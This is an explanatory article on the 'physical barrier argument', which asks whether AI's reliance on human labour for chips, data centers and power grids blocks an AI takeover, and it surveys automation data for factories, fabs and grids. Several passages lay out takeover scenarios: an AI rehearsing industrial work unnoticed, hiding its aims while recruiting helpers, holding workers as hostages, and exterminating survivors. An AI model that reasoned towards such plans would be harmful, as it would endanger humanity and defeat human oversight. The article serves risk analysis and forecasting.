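# How fast robots and industrial automation could end AI's dependence on human hands

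## What is the physical barrier argument?

The physical barrier argument is a reason to doubt that artificial intelligence could take over the world. AI software runs on chips in data centers, which draw electricity from power plants. People build and maintain all of these. According to the argument, AI cannot take over while it depends on that work, or could not survive for long after taking over.

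The argument answers a fear common among people who study AI risk, that systems more capable than humans will pursue goals nobody intended and, in doing so, take power from humanity or kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, has described the most dramatic version, comparing losing a conflict with such a system to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, pointed out that this would endanger the AI too, because it would have killed the power plant crews and chip engineers it depends on.

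In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. AI systems run on chips, buildings and electric power.
2. People make, operate and repair these things, and the things wear out.
3. An AI that killed those people, or lost their cooperation, would therefore soon stop running.
4. An AI with long-term goals has to keep running in order to pursue them.
5. So AI cannot take over, or would not try to, until machines can do the work that people now do.

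The first two steps describe current conditions, and few people dispute them. AI Impacts puts the working life of a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, at about five to seven years. Replacements depend on one of the world's most complicated supply chains, with only a few key firms at each stage and much of the know-how in engineers' heads. An AI left without people might keep running on its existing chips for some years, but only if it had power, and grids need constant work by human crews. "Soon" in step 3 therefore probably depends more on how long the grid would last than on how long the chips would.

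AI Impacts grants that a very capable AI might simply learn these trades. Before killing everyone, though, the AI would want to be sure it could do the work, so it would have to practise by making real chips and running a real grid. People would notice that much more easily than they would notice a hidden flaw in the system's goals, but only as long as the practice looks odd. Once companies pay to have machines run their chip plants and power stations, an AI can practise in the open.

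The weaker conclusion, that AI would not try, also assumes that the AI cares whether it keeps running. AI Impacts accepts that a system without long-term goals might not care. Such a system would also have less reason to gather power, though the group does not rule out something like a murder-suicide.

### Seizing control, keeping it, and outliving humanity

Some people use the argument to claim that AI cannot seize control, others that it could not keep control, and others that it could not survive human extinction. Support for one claim may not strengthen the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about AI catastrophes in general. It treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes, each with its own burden of proof, and notes that people could lose all say over the future while remaining alive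 and even prosperous.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, has defended the claim about seizing control in replies to readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI. He imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, and asked how it would build an army. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. Workers would guess what they were making, and some would report it. A deserted island would need ports and airports first, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small workshops scattered around the world could make small arms but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war. When a reader brought up the Europeans' conquest of North America, Lee answered that their big advantage, apart from disease, was the weapons they brought, and that without those they would have needed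 decades to make a gun.

The argument is about an AI that starts with no physical assets while people are paying attention. It does not address whether the AI could outlast humanity. Lee agrees that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it then turned on them, which is why he wants to keep it away from weapons and key infrastructure.

The claim about keeping control is harder to defend. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the philosopher Adam Bales, describes takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that disempowers humans. This could happen without anyone dying or even stopping work. Governments have always depended on the labour of the people they rule, and an AI in power could do the same for as long as it could keep people at their jobs.

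Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell a story in which AI systems take over while they still need people. Two AI systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A minority of humanity sides with them, a global war kills a large portion of the population, and the AI side wins. The survivors lead pleasant, supervised lives. The AI systems then build a fleet of robots that can run an economy without people, and the survivors don't notice because they no longer have the power to investigate such things. The survivors are exterminated last. The story is coherent, but it is an illustration and not evidence that events would go this way. Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on such risks, adds that an AI which has secured control does not need to hurry, so the step from control to extinction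 could take as long as the robots take to build.

AI strictly needs independence from human work only if it is to outlive humanity. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, led a team that examined how AI might wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, pathogens or greenhouse gases. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, he listed four requirements. The AI would need extinction as an objective, control of the physical systems that pose the threat, the ability to get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without people to support it. He included the last because people are numerous and scattered. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and an AI that meant to kill the rest would have to keep working after society had collapsed.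 It would not have to survive indefinitely, so stockpiled chips and fuel might be enough.

### Self-sufficient AI and the people it still needs

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defined a self-sufficient AI population in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. It is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, industry, power supply and robots that support them, such that if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". In her test, a plague kills everyone, and AI counts as self-sufficient on the day the plague strikes if the machines could survive and keep growing for centuries afterwards.

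To pass Cotra's test, robots would have to repair the power system and the buildings continuously. At first the AI systems could multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. After that they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power plants. The AI production stack is this whole chain, from mines to data centers, along with whoever or whatever operates it. Cotra also expects that long-run growth would require new science, as old sources of materials and energy ran out. Her definition is stricter than the barrier argument needs because it requires growth. An AI population that could maintain its numbers for a century but never increase them would fail her test, even though it would disprove the prediction that it would collapse.

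Self-sufficiency in this sense depends on deployment as well as ability. Suppose an AI could run every power plant through robots, but people still do the work and nobody has built the robots. If the plague came, the AI would know how to run the plants but have no robots to do it, and it might not manage to build them before the grid failed. Cotra counts this as an advantage of the definition, because forecasters using it must estimate how fast industry would adopt such systems. She thinks adoption would trail ability by no more than a couple of years, since AI companies and chip makers have strong reasons to automate their own work. Someone who expects permits, capital costs and habit to stretch that lag to decades can agree with her about what AI will be able to do and still forecast a much later date.

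Before becoming fully self-sufficient, AI would reach a weaker milestone where it needs only a small number of people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee discuss how many people AI still needs at a given time. Cotra guesses that it needs tens of millions today. She would like someone to map the production stack, work out the real figure and track it as it shrinks, because the danger changes long before it reaches zero. An AI that needs a million people has to keep a small country's worth of workers on its side, while one that needs a thousand could get by with a few willing defectors or hostages. Cotra also expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs, and nobody can tell whether those people are replaceable.

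The skill of the remaining people matters as well as their number. Cotra described AI-directed human labour, in which workers with no special training wear head cameras and earpieces while an AI watches and tells them what to do next. Lee agreed that a society could run this way in principle, a decade or more before robots could replace the people in it, though he hoped nobody would put up with it. He did not accept that a thousand workers, or even thousands, would be enough, because the jobs that are hard to automate are scattered across the world, in mines and crawl spaces and up telephone poles. If a machine at a mine in Chile can do 99% of the work, somebody still has to be in Chile to do the other 1%.

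### The barrier as an interval between two dates

Under the physical barrier argument, people are protected only between the arrival of AI able to attempt a takeover and the arrival of enough automated industry to do without people. If those dates are 2028 and 2045, people have seventeen years to catch and correct dangerous systems, but if they are 2032 and 2033, people have only one year. If companies automate the production stack for ordinary commercial reasons before any AI is capable of a takeover, there is no period of protection. Cotra and Lee disagree widely about the second date. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty.

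An AI good enough to plan a takeover is probably also good enough to design robots and manage construction sites, so once it exists, automated industry should arrive sooner.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes how AI able to sustain and expand an economy entirely without humans would end humanity's trade leverage, and credits the idea to a 1951 text by Alan Turing. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, turns the idea into a bargaining model, which suggests that the leverage fades before AI can do entirely without humans. In the model, an AI that doesn't care about people divides a fixed stock of resources with them. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep if people got too little to go on working. People's cooperation is therefore worth 1 − θ of the AI's output, and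 the AI will give up at most that share of the resources to get it. If people need a share x to live as well as they did before AI, trade can protect them only while θ is below 1 − x.

If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, Mohseni's payoff formula gives an x of one quarter. In that case, once the AI can maintain three quarters of its output without people, any deal it would accept leaves them worse off than before, even though it would still fail the plague test. Dependence also doesn't help everyone equally. If several groups can supply the same input, they undercut one another and none of them gains, so only those who control something the AI cannot get elsewhere have leverage. These results apply to an AI that does not care about people at all. Mohseni also models AIs that care about people to varying degrees, and finds that once an AI no longer needs people, they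 can remain as well off as before only if it cares about them enough. Mohseni assumes, but does not show, that AI's independence will grow. He recommends monitoring how much of AI's labour, chips and power still requires humans, and using the time during which AI remains dependent.

The later date might also come by a route that bypasses conventional factories, although robots are the route that people can measure today. In a book that Lee reviewed in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe trees as self-replicating factories that make wood out of air. They conclude that an intelligence with a deep enough grasp of biochemistry could build similar factories. Lee doubts that it is so simple. Cotra declines to assign a very low probability to such technology. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure,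 but not necessarily nanotech* takes the position stated in its title.

### Robots and doubling times

The word "robot" covers very different machines. Fixed arms stand in one place on a factory floor and weld, paint or move parts. Wheeled robots include warehouse carts, self-driving cars and the sidewalk delivery boxes Lee has written about, which carry lunch at four miles an hour. Four-legged robots can climb stairs and cross rough ground, which suits them to inspection rounds. Drones fly, and humanoids are shaped roughly like people so they can use the tools, doors and ladders that people already use.

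Lee thinks humanoids are the robots to watch. He expects cheap specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs, while a person brings parts to the robot arm or fixes it when it jams, and he thinks that arrangement could last a long time. Cotra would count any machine that takes over a step in the production stack, but like Lee, she expects the last and most unusual jobs to need general-purpose robots.

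Much of the disagreement about dates is about doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double. At steady growth of g per year, it is ln 2 / ln(1+g) years, so a quantity growing 41% a year doubles about every two years, and one growing 100% a year doubles every year. Cotra gave the example of a factory system that makes 1,000 capable robots this year, 2,000 the next and 4,000 the year after. Ten doublings bring yearly output to about a million, and seven more take it past 100 million. Those seventeen doublings take seventeen years if output doubles every year, or eight and a half if it doubles every six months.

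Lee accepts that production trends of this kind are fairly predictable once they are well under way, but he has doubts about how long each robot will last. Self-sufficiency depends on the number of robots in use at a given time (the operational stock), and breakdowns affect that number as much as output does. If a plant ships 1,000 robots a week, and each wears out an elbow motor after a week and is not worth repairing, there will never be more than about 1,000 in use.

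## How far have factories gone towards running without people?

Most of the robots that do physical work today are in factories. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body whose members include robot makers, collects figures from nearly all suppliers. According to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, about 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, up 9% from the year before. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, up 11%, including 354,000 (59%) in China.

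At 9% a year, the stock of robots doubles about every eight years. Yearly installations have grown at much the same pace, from 254,000 in 2015 to 603,000 in 2025 (Popa, 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*). This is far slower than the doublings every year or six months in Cotra's example. The IFR doesn't expect growth to speed up. It forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which is growth of about 7% a year and would double installations in about ten years.

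Lee's worry about robots that wear out within weeks does not apply to these machines, though they have people to maintain them. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) put the stock at 4,663,773 for 2024. If no robot had left service the next year, the total would have reached nearly 5.3 million, so the reported 5 million implies that roughly 200,000 did, or about 4%. This estimate is rough because IFR estimates the stock and does not count machines on factory floors.

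The growth rate reflects how many robots factory owners choose to order, which varies a lot from year to year. Worldwide installations barely changed in 2024, while American installations fell 9% that year and rose 12% the next. In 2025, suppliers delivered almost 60,000 more robots to China than in any earlier year. The eight-year figure is therefore a fair description of growth under ordinary commercial demand, but a poor guide to how fast the industry could grow if somebody badly wanted more robots.

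### China's robot strategy

China had about 2 million industrial robots in 2024, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan, the next largest user. Its national robotics strategy is ten years old. The newest version, part of the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, directs AI research towards physical uses and makes robots a main driver of growth. In January 2026 the industry ministry and other departments added a plan to spread AI through manufacturing, according to a report on "dark factories" for the state news agency Xinhua (Wu and Hong, 2026, *探访“黑灯工厂”*).

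The strategy also aims at self-reliance. IFR reports that Chinese suppliers' share of the robots installed in China rose from 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2024, then slipped to 55% in 2025. They are strongest in metal and machinery, with 85% of that market in 2024. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) adds that installations in that sector rose 44% in 2025, to 78,700. This growth matters more for the barrier argument than a similar rise in, say, food packing, because these industries make equipment that other factories need.

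Even so, IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by only 5% to 10% a year until 2029. The South China Morning Post cited a Chinese government count of nearly 370,000 industrial robots produced in the first half of 2025, more than IFR recorded as installed in China in the whole year. Exports and a broader definition of "robot" may explain much of the gap, and combining the two series would be misleading.

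### Robot density and its pitfalls

Robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, allows comparisons between countries of very different sizes. The 2024 figures below come from the IFR, and the last column inverts them to show the number of manufacturing employees per robot.

| | Robots per 10,000 employees | Employees per robot |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 | 8 |
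| Singapore | 818 | 12 |
| Germany | 449 | 22 |
| Japan | 446 | 22 |
| United States | 307 | 33 |
| China | 166 | 60 |
| World | 132 | 76 |

South Korea's big electronics and car industries buy most of its robots. Singapore has a fairly small stock of robots, but its robot density is high because it has few manufacturing workers. Both countries, along with Germany, lead the newer ranking in IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026), released in November.

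China used to rank third in the world in robot density. Müller gave it 567 robots per 10,000 employees for 2024, well ahead of Germany. In April 2026 IFR cut the figure for the same year to 166, which put China 22nd. The figure fell because IFR used a higher count of workers, while its count of Chinese robots had not fallen.

The blog post *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, by ameliakmichael, had already identified the problem. It divided the robot stock by the published density to recover the workforce that IFR must have used, about 37 million people. This was close to the figure in China's statistical yearbook for manufacturing employees in "urban non-private units", a category that dates from the command economy and leaves out private companies. But the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 2)* (2024) reports that manufacturing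 companies and other legal entities employed 104.8 million people at the end of 2023, and self-employed units another 18.4 million.

Dividing China's 2023 robot stock by 105 million workers, ameliakmichael got 167 robots per 10,000 workers, almost exactly IFR's later figure of 166. The match is partly luck, because IFR's figure is for 2024, when China had more robots, and seems to count more workers. China had 43.5% of the world's robots that year, or about 2.03 million, so a density of 166 implies some 122 million workers. This suggests that IFR included the self-employed. Without them, China's 2024 density would be about 194. Either number is defensible, and both are far below 567.

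Robot density has bigger flaws than inaccurate census figures as a measure of how close industry is to running without people. It counts only industrial robots, which are mostly programmable arms and similar handling machines. It leaves out computer-controlled machine tools that cut metal, conveyors, bottling lines, and the pumps and valves in chemical plants. An oil refinery can run with a small crew and hardly any robots. A robot that welds day and night counts the same as one that stacks boxes for an hour. If a country closes its clothing factories, its density rises even if nobody buys a robot. The measure also covers only manufacturing, so it excludes mines, power plants and building sites, which are all part of the AI production stack.

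Robot density would miss the main automation at an ore-processing plant owned by the Chinese steelmaker Ansteel, because no robot statistic includes the ore-grinding mills that do the heavy work. Wu and Hong describe two of these large rotating drums, called ball mills, with inspection and cleaning robots moving around them. Staff run the whole process from a control centre two kilometres away.

### What lights-out factories do

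A lights-out factory is one whose production floor runs without people for long stretches. Chinese companies and media often call it a "dark factory". Neither term indicates how long the stretches are or who is on standby outside, and most of the published details come from the companies themselves.

FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine controllers, has the longest record. It began the work in the 1980s and announced in 2001 that it was using lights-out methods. In Machine Design's *Barely There*, Jerry Perez, an executive at FANUC's American arm, describes the operation as "robots making robots, robots making the motors", with the controllers and circuit boards made the same way. The article cites one estimate that the factory makes 50 robots every 24 hours and can run untended for up to 30 days. *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021), from the American trade association AMT, repeats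 both numbers as fact. They may well be right, but the repetition doesn't independently confirm them.

This example looks the most like the self-reproducing industry that Cotra has in mind. At 50 a day, the plant would make about 18,000 robots a year, or 3% of worldwide installations. Neither article gives the number of people who work there. The 30-day limit suggests that somebody has to come at least once a month, presumably to bring parts, take away finished robots and service the machines. The plant also still needs people elsewhere to supply its metal and chips.

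Xiaomi's phone factory in Changping, on the edge of Beijing, is newer and much faster. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, said that it has 11 production lines and that "100% of the key processes are automated", New Atlas reported. The stated output is about one phone every three seconds around the clock, which would be some 10 million a year. All About Industries instead gives one phone per second. Nobody outside the company appears to have measured the output.

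Lei's claim covers only "key" processes, so people may still work in the others. Asia Business Daily's *Xiaomi's 'Dark Factory' Gains Attention Abroad* describes dark corridors lit only by monitors and sensors, but it takes this from Xiaomi's own video. It also mentions that the designers originally included roof skylights for workers. A Tsinghua University group that toured the phone line in April 2025 gave a more modest account, writing that automated maintenance was "reducing manual oversight". Reduced oversight still requires people, but the group did not report how many, or how long the lines can run before someone has to step in.

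The reporters Wu and Hong visited Shenyang Machine Tool's plant, which makes equipment for other factories, at ten o'clock at night. Driverless carts carried workpieces to more than a dozen large machining centres, where robot arms picked them up and clamped them in place. The reporters saw almost nobody. A manager said that each worker used to look after at most two machines, loading and unloading them by hand, and that the new line had raised efficiency by 50%. The company has converted three workshops in this way and says they can run 24 hours a day. Its AI system also monitors key areas for open flames and people smoking, which suggests that people still go in at times. The account is first-hand, but the reporters work for a government that is promoting such factories.

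Reports on other Chinese factories give even less detail. Xinhua's *Inside Xi'an's Smart "Lights-Out" Car Factory* (2026) puts a Geely plant's capacity at 300,000 cars a year but gives no staff figure. Yan's *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China* (2026) reports that an "unmanned" assembly line at TCL's air-conditioner plant in Guangzhou produces one unit every seven seconds. An assembly line without workers is an achievement, but the rest of the plant, from the loading dock to the repair shop, may still have workers.

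A factory can be dark in some rooms and staffed in others. Xiaomi's appliance plant in Wuhan has six workshops, and RobotDyn's *Xiaomi’s New Factory Operates Smoothly in the Dark* names two that need no lighting, for die casting and sheet metal. Both jobs repeatedly make the same shapes from the same material. AMT advised manufacturers in 2021 to think about lights-out processes instead of whole lights-out factories, and the evidence from 2026 still mostly fits that advice.

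### Why the last few percent are hard

Unattended production works best where nothing changes. *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* (Singh, 2026) gives the example of a machining cell that makes one part for weeks and can run overnight without people. A new product mix or a fixture that drifts out of position can stop it. Even Siemens, which sells software for such factories, says that a dark factory is easy for a standard product on a fixed schedule and gets harder as variants multiply. Siemens describes people monitoring the factory remotely, receiving alerts and intervening.

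At high production speeds, even rare faults happen often. Suppose one phone in 100,000 jams Xiaomi's machinery in a way that only a human hand can clear. At one phone every three seconds, that would happen about twice a week. To go 30 days without help, as FANUC reportedly can, the plant would have to make 864,000 phones without one such jam. The jams will also differ, so a machine designed to clear one of them will do little about the rest.

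In 2017 and 2018, Tesla tried to build the Model 3 on an unusually automated line, and output fell months behind the target of 5,000 cars a week. A robot meant to lay fibreglass mats on battery packs kept failing because machines were bad at picking up fluffy material. Tesla then tested the car without the mats and found that it did not need them. The company also removed a complicated network of conveyors and gave some of the work back to people. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote in April 2018 that the excessive automation had been his mistake and that humans were underrated.

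Some of Tesla's trouble with the Model 3 line eight years ago came from bad planning, since it had automated a step that it could have deleted. IFR says that better AI, machine vision and sensors are now widening the range of jobs robots can do, and it expects wide use of AI with conventional industrial robots within five to ten years. The Model 3 line shows the risk of automating a process before it is stable, but it doesn't prove that people will always be needed.

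Cost also keeps people in factories. Singh lists what a plant must buy before it can run unattended, including duplicate sensors, automatic inspection, and equipment to clear metal chips and coolant. Firms with steady orders earn the money back, but workshops that make short runs rarely do. One technician who looks after twenty machines is cheap by comparison. A company will normally stop automating once the next machine costs more than the person it would replace. Removing the last worker brings the company no special benefit, but it would greatly benefit an AI that wanted to be independent of people. Today's staffing levels therefore probably overstate how many people a factory strictly needs, though no published case shows a factory that needs none.

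Some of the remaining staff would be easier to replace than others. Ansteel's operators already work through screens from two kilometres away, so a sufficiently good AI could take over from them without any new robot. Maintenance workers would be harder to replace. Many companies are trying to build "digital twins", computer models that use live data to predict when a machine will fail. Singh reports that most of these efforts are still pilots or narrow applications, and that many of the installed systems can only display information, not act on the equipment. Even if an AI reads the warnings, in most factories a person still has to change the worn part.

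## Which jobs in chip plants, data centers and power grids still need people?

### Chip plants

People rarely touch the product in a modern chip plant, or fab. Each silicon wafer goes through hundreds of processing steps over many weeks. Overhead rails carry sealed boxes of wafers from machine to machine, the machines unload and process the wafers, and software decides where each box goes next. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, says in its annual report for 2025 that it has added AI to its scheduling software and is extending automated transport between separate fab areas. Some older fabs have ceilings too low for rails, and robot makers hope to sell them wheeled robots that carry the boxes.

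Even so, TSMC had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025, 8% more than a year earlier. They included 24,917 technicians and 44,690 professionals. The number of technicians grew by only 2%, while the number of professionals grew by 10%, so expansion seems to depend more on adding specialists than technicians. The total includes researchers, managers and office staff, so keeping the existing fabs running would take fewer people. But the total leaves out contractors, such as more than 1,800 external security staff, and the engineers whom equipment makers send to service their machines.

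Preventive maintenance is the job that most clearly needs human hands. It involves inspecting, replacing and calibrating parts before they fail. In April 2026, SEMI, the chip industry's trade and standards body, released a white paper on automating this work. Shim reports in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation* that maintenance still relies heavily on manual work, and that more than 97% of component logistics are unsuitable for robots because they weren't designed for robotic handling. So even if a robot could install a new pump, a person would probably have to unpack it and bring it to the machine.

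Shim also gives an average of more than eight years between the industry recognizing that it needs common standards and fabs deploying them. SEMICON Korea's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs*, the summary of a conference talk that appears to draw on the same survey, instead gives 8.23 years as the average time the industry expects to need to fully automate preventive maintenance. The second version is easier to interpret. SEMI's *Smart Manufacturing Initiative* page dates the survey to 2025, which would put full automation in about 2033. That is sooner than the ten years in which Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not, but the figure is an average of opinions about one kind of work in one industry.

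SEMI blames the delay on poor coordination rather than technology. Machines have no standard places for a robot to grip or connect, and manufacturers label their data differently. In the survey, 87.3% named equipment that was not built for automation as a major obstacle. SEMI develops industry standards, so it has some reason to see missing standards as the problem. Joel Warner, an engineer at Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, said in a talk covered by Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs* that robots still struggled to put an O-ring (a rubber seal) into a machine or drive in a screw. He said this in early 2025 or before, so robot hands may have improved since. Both explanations could be right, since a machine whose parts slide in like cartridges would require less dexterity from a robot. But a new design wouldn't change the machines that fabs already own, which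 often stay in use for well over a decade.

Chip makers have reasons beyond saving on wages to automate maintenance. People bring contamination into the cleanroom, each technician does the job slightly differently, and some of the materials are hazardous. A fab might therefore keep replacing people after other kinds of factories would stop.

So far the attempts are small. Lam Research, which makes chip equipment, has put a maintenance robot into a customer's production fab, but robots of this type work under human direction. Samsung has set up an organisation to develop fab robots, and Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects it to target preventive maintenance first. Samsung is also working with its rivals SK Hynix and Micron on common charging standards for mobile fab robots (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*),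 which would let robots from different makers share chargers (Uko, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*). This cooperation suggests that the three companies expect to buy many robots, but the industry is still at an early stage if it has yet to settle how to charge them.

Automation is further along in inspection. GlobalFoundries, an American chip maker, has two four-legged Spot robots walking the floors beneath the cleanroom at its Singapore plant, where pumps and gas lines feed the machines above. They made more than 90,000 inspections between April and November 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Atlas Enters a Chip Fab Four Years After Spot Learned the Route* (2026). Their maker, Boston Dynamics, claims that 99% of missions succeeded. Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026) reports that GlobalFoundries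 will start testing Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid, in early 2027. The companies have not announced which tasks it will try.

### Data centers

A data center can run for long periods with little physical work. Cooling systems adjust themselves, batteries and generators take over when the grid fails, and software moves computing tasks away from broken servers. But people still install and replace the servers, run the cables, service the cooling, and test and repair the backup power. The Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centers, forecast in 2021 that the world's data centers would need nearly 2.3 million staff by 2025, though most of those data centers do not mainly run AI.

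Data center staff are getting harder to find. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 800 owners and operators in the spring of 2026 and found that 53% had difficulty finding qualified people, up from 46% a year earlier. The widest skills gaps were in electrical work and among junior operations staff, each reported by 38%. Much of the shortage comes from the rush to build new sites, so these figures are a poor guide to how many people a finished data center needs. But the shortage does give operators a reason to buy robots, even if the robots are no cheaper than people.

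The survey also asked what operators would let AI decide, assuming that it had adequate training on past data:

| Decision | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Controlling equipment, such as cooling setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Changing the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

Most operators would let AI interpret a reading, but fewer than a third would let it adjust the cooling, even within fixed limits. These are limits on permission, which a company could lift in an afternoon without any new machine. Donnellan and colleagues expect the answers to change a lot as operators gain experience with specialised tools. The sample also leans towards ordinary business computing. Only 24% of respondents had any of the high-power racks typical of AI, and the companies that train the largest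 models may trust their own systems more.

Human staff can cause outages as well as fix them. Of the operators who had suffered a damaging outage, 89% thought better management, processes or configuration would have prevented it. An AI in charge might avoid some of these failures, but it would still need someone to repair the hardware. Power problems were the main cause of 56% of operators' most recent serious outages. These problems usually come from batteries, transfer switches and generators, which are heavy equipment that somebody has to open up and fix.

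Robots in data centers are so far more capable of inspection than of handling equipment. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) lists patrols for heat and leaks as practical in the near term, along with pressing buttons and opening doors under remote control. Cabling remains hard because it takes dexterity and a small mistake can cause an outage. Swapping server parts is more feasible in racks designed for robots than in older halls with equipment from many makers. The article gives a rough timetable in which basic handling tasks become partly autonomous between early 2028 and early 2030. This is a trade publication's judgement, and no large trial supports it.

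An operator can also avoid repairs altogether. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container with 864 servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands and left it there for two years. The servers failed at about one eighth of the rate of a comparable group on land, probably because the container was filled with dry nitrogen and had no people inside to jostle the equipment. They were ordinary servers rather than densely packed AI chips, and they drew their power from land. But the trial makes it plausible that a data center designed to tolerate broken parts could keep running for years without staff, as long as it had electricity.

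### Power grids

Much of the work of running a grid is done remotely. Automatic systems adjust the generators from second to second to keep supply matched to demand. Operators in control rooms plan which plants will run, deal with faults, and can open and close switches at distant substations, most of which have no permanent staff. Only about 10,000 people in the United States do this kind of dispatching, according to labour statistics. Like the operators at Ansteel's ore plant, they work through screens, so AI could take over much of the job without robots.

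Remote control of a power grid sometimes fails, and then people have to operate the switches on site. In December 2015, hackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian power distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers by opening switches at substations. The companies restored power within hours by sending crews to close the switches by hand. An AI that ran the grid without people would need robots at thousands of scattered sites to do the same.

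The United States has about 120,000 power-line workers, roughly twelve for every dispatcher. They replace poles and transformers, cut back trees and splice broken wires, often in bad weather and far from a road. After a large hurricane, utilities bring in tens of thousands of workers from other states. Lee's point about the last 1% of a job applies especially to line repair, because nobody can predict which pole will fall.

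Staffing at power plants depends on the type of plant. A gas plant may employ a few dozen people. Companies run many dams, wind farms and solar farms remotely and send technicians when something breaks. An American nuclear plant typically has 500 to 800 employees and brings in hundreds of contractors every 18 to 24 months to refuel and overhaul the reactor. Boilers, turbines and cooling pumps wear out, and replacing their parts can mean lifting many tonnes through spaces designed for human crews.

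Supplying fuel also takes miners, drillers, pipeline crews and train drivers. How long a plant could run without them depends on its fuel. A gas plant usually keeps little fuel on site and relies on the pipeline, while a coal plant can often burn its stockpile for weeks or months. A reactor can run until its next refuelling, although its safety systems and operators would probably shut it down much earlier. Solar panels and wind turbines need no fuel, so an AI without human help would do best with these and plenty of batteries.

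Utilities have automated inspection more than repair. Many use drones to photograph lines and towers. LineScout, a robot developed by the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, rolls along live high-voltage lines, gets past obstacles and can do small jobs such as tightening bolts. In China, utilities use robots on bucket trucks to strip and connect live wires, while a crew positions the truck and supervises. These machines protect workers from electric shock but don't replace the crew. People still have to rebuild lines after storms, which involves clearing trees and setting new poles. If people vanished, line damage and lack of fuel would probably shut down the grid long before the absence of control-room operators mattered.

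### What the manuals leave out

Even robots with perfect hands would need to know what to do. In their *Asterisk* debate, Cotra and Lee disagree about how much of this knowledge exists only in workers' heads. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know, for example, which settings keep a particular machine from developing a particular problem, and much of this knowledge isn't in any manual.

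TSMC's training policy suggests that knowledge gained through experience matters. The company plans for 70% of staff learning to come from experience, 20% from feedback and guidance, and 10% from formal education and training. Semiconductor Engineering's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs*, an abstract of the SEMI white paper, describes today's maintenance as "labor-intensive" and "experience-based".

Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge before it is needed, because automating a Taiwanese technician's work is profitable. They would use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a reward when they work. She also replies that AI may become so good at learning that it can do without the missing knowledge. It could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error, as a new employee does.

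Chipmakers have already begun to capture some of this knowledge. TSMC says it is turning years of manufacturing experience into standard software processes. Fabs also record a great deal automatically. The blog post *Semiconductor Fabs III* gives the example of a chip whose threshold voltage, the voltage at which its transistors switch on, is badly wrong. Engineers can trace the fault to one or two machines that make a thin insulating layer, then search those machines' signals and maintenance history for the cause. An AI with access to the same records could do much of this work. The records are less likely to show how tightly an experienced technician fits a seal, or what odd noise makes him stop a pump. To learn those things, a company would have to put cameras and sensors on its workers or let robots practise.

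Lee doubted that the profit motive is as strong as Cotra thinks. He expected that fabs have already automated most of their routine tasks, and asked whether they would run much faster without people. If not, the owner would save only the salaries, which are small next to the cost of the machines. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, answered that a shortage of trained workers keeps hampering American efforts to make more chips at home. Cotra added that demand for AI chips is outgrowing TSMC's capacity, so the gain would come from building more fabs rather than slightly speeding up an existing one. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but suspected that the shortage was of expertise that is hard to write down. That difficulty is a reason to expect slow progress, but it also makes the expertise more valuable to anyone who can capture it.

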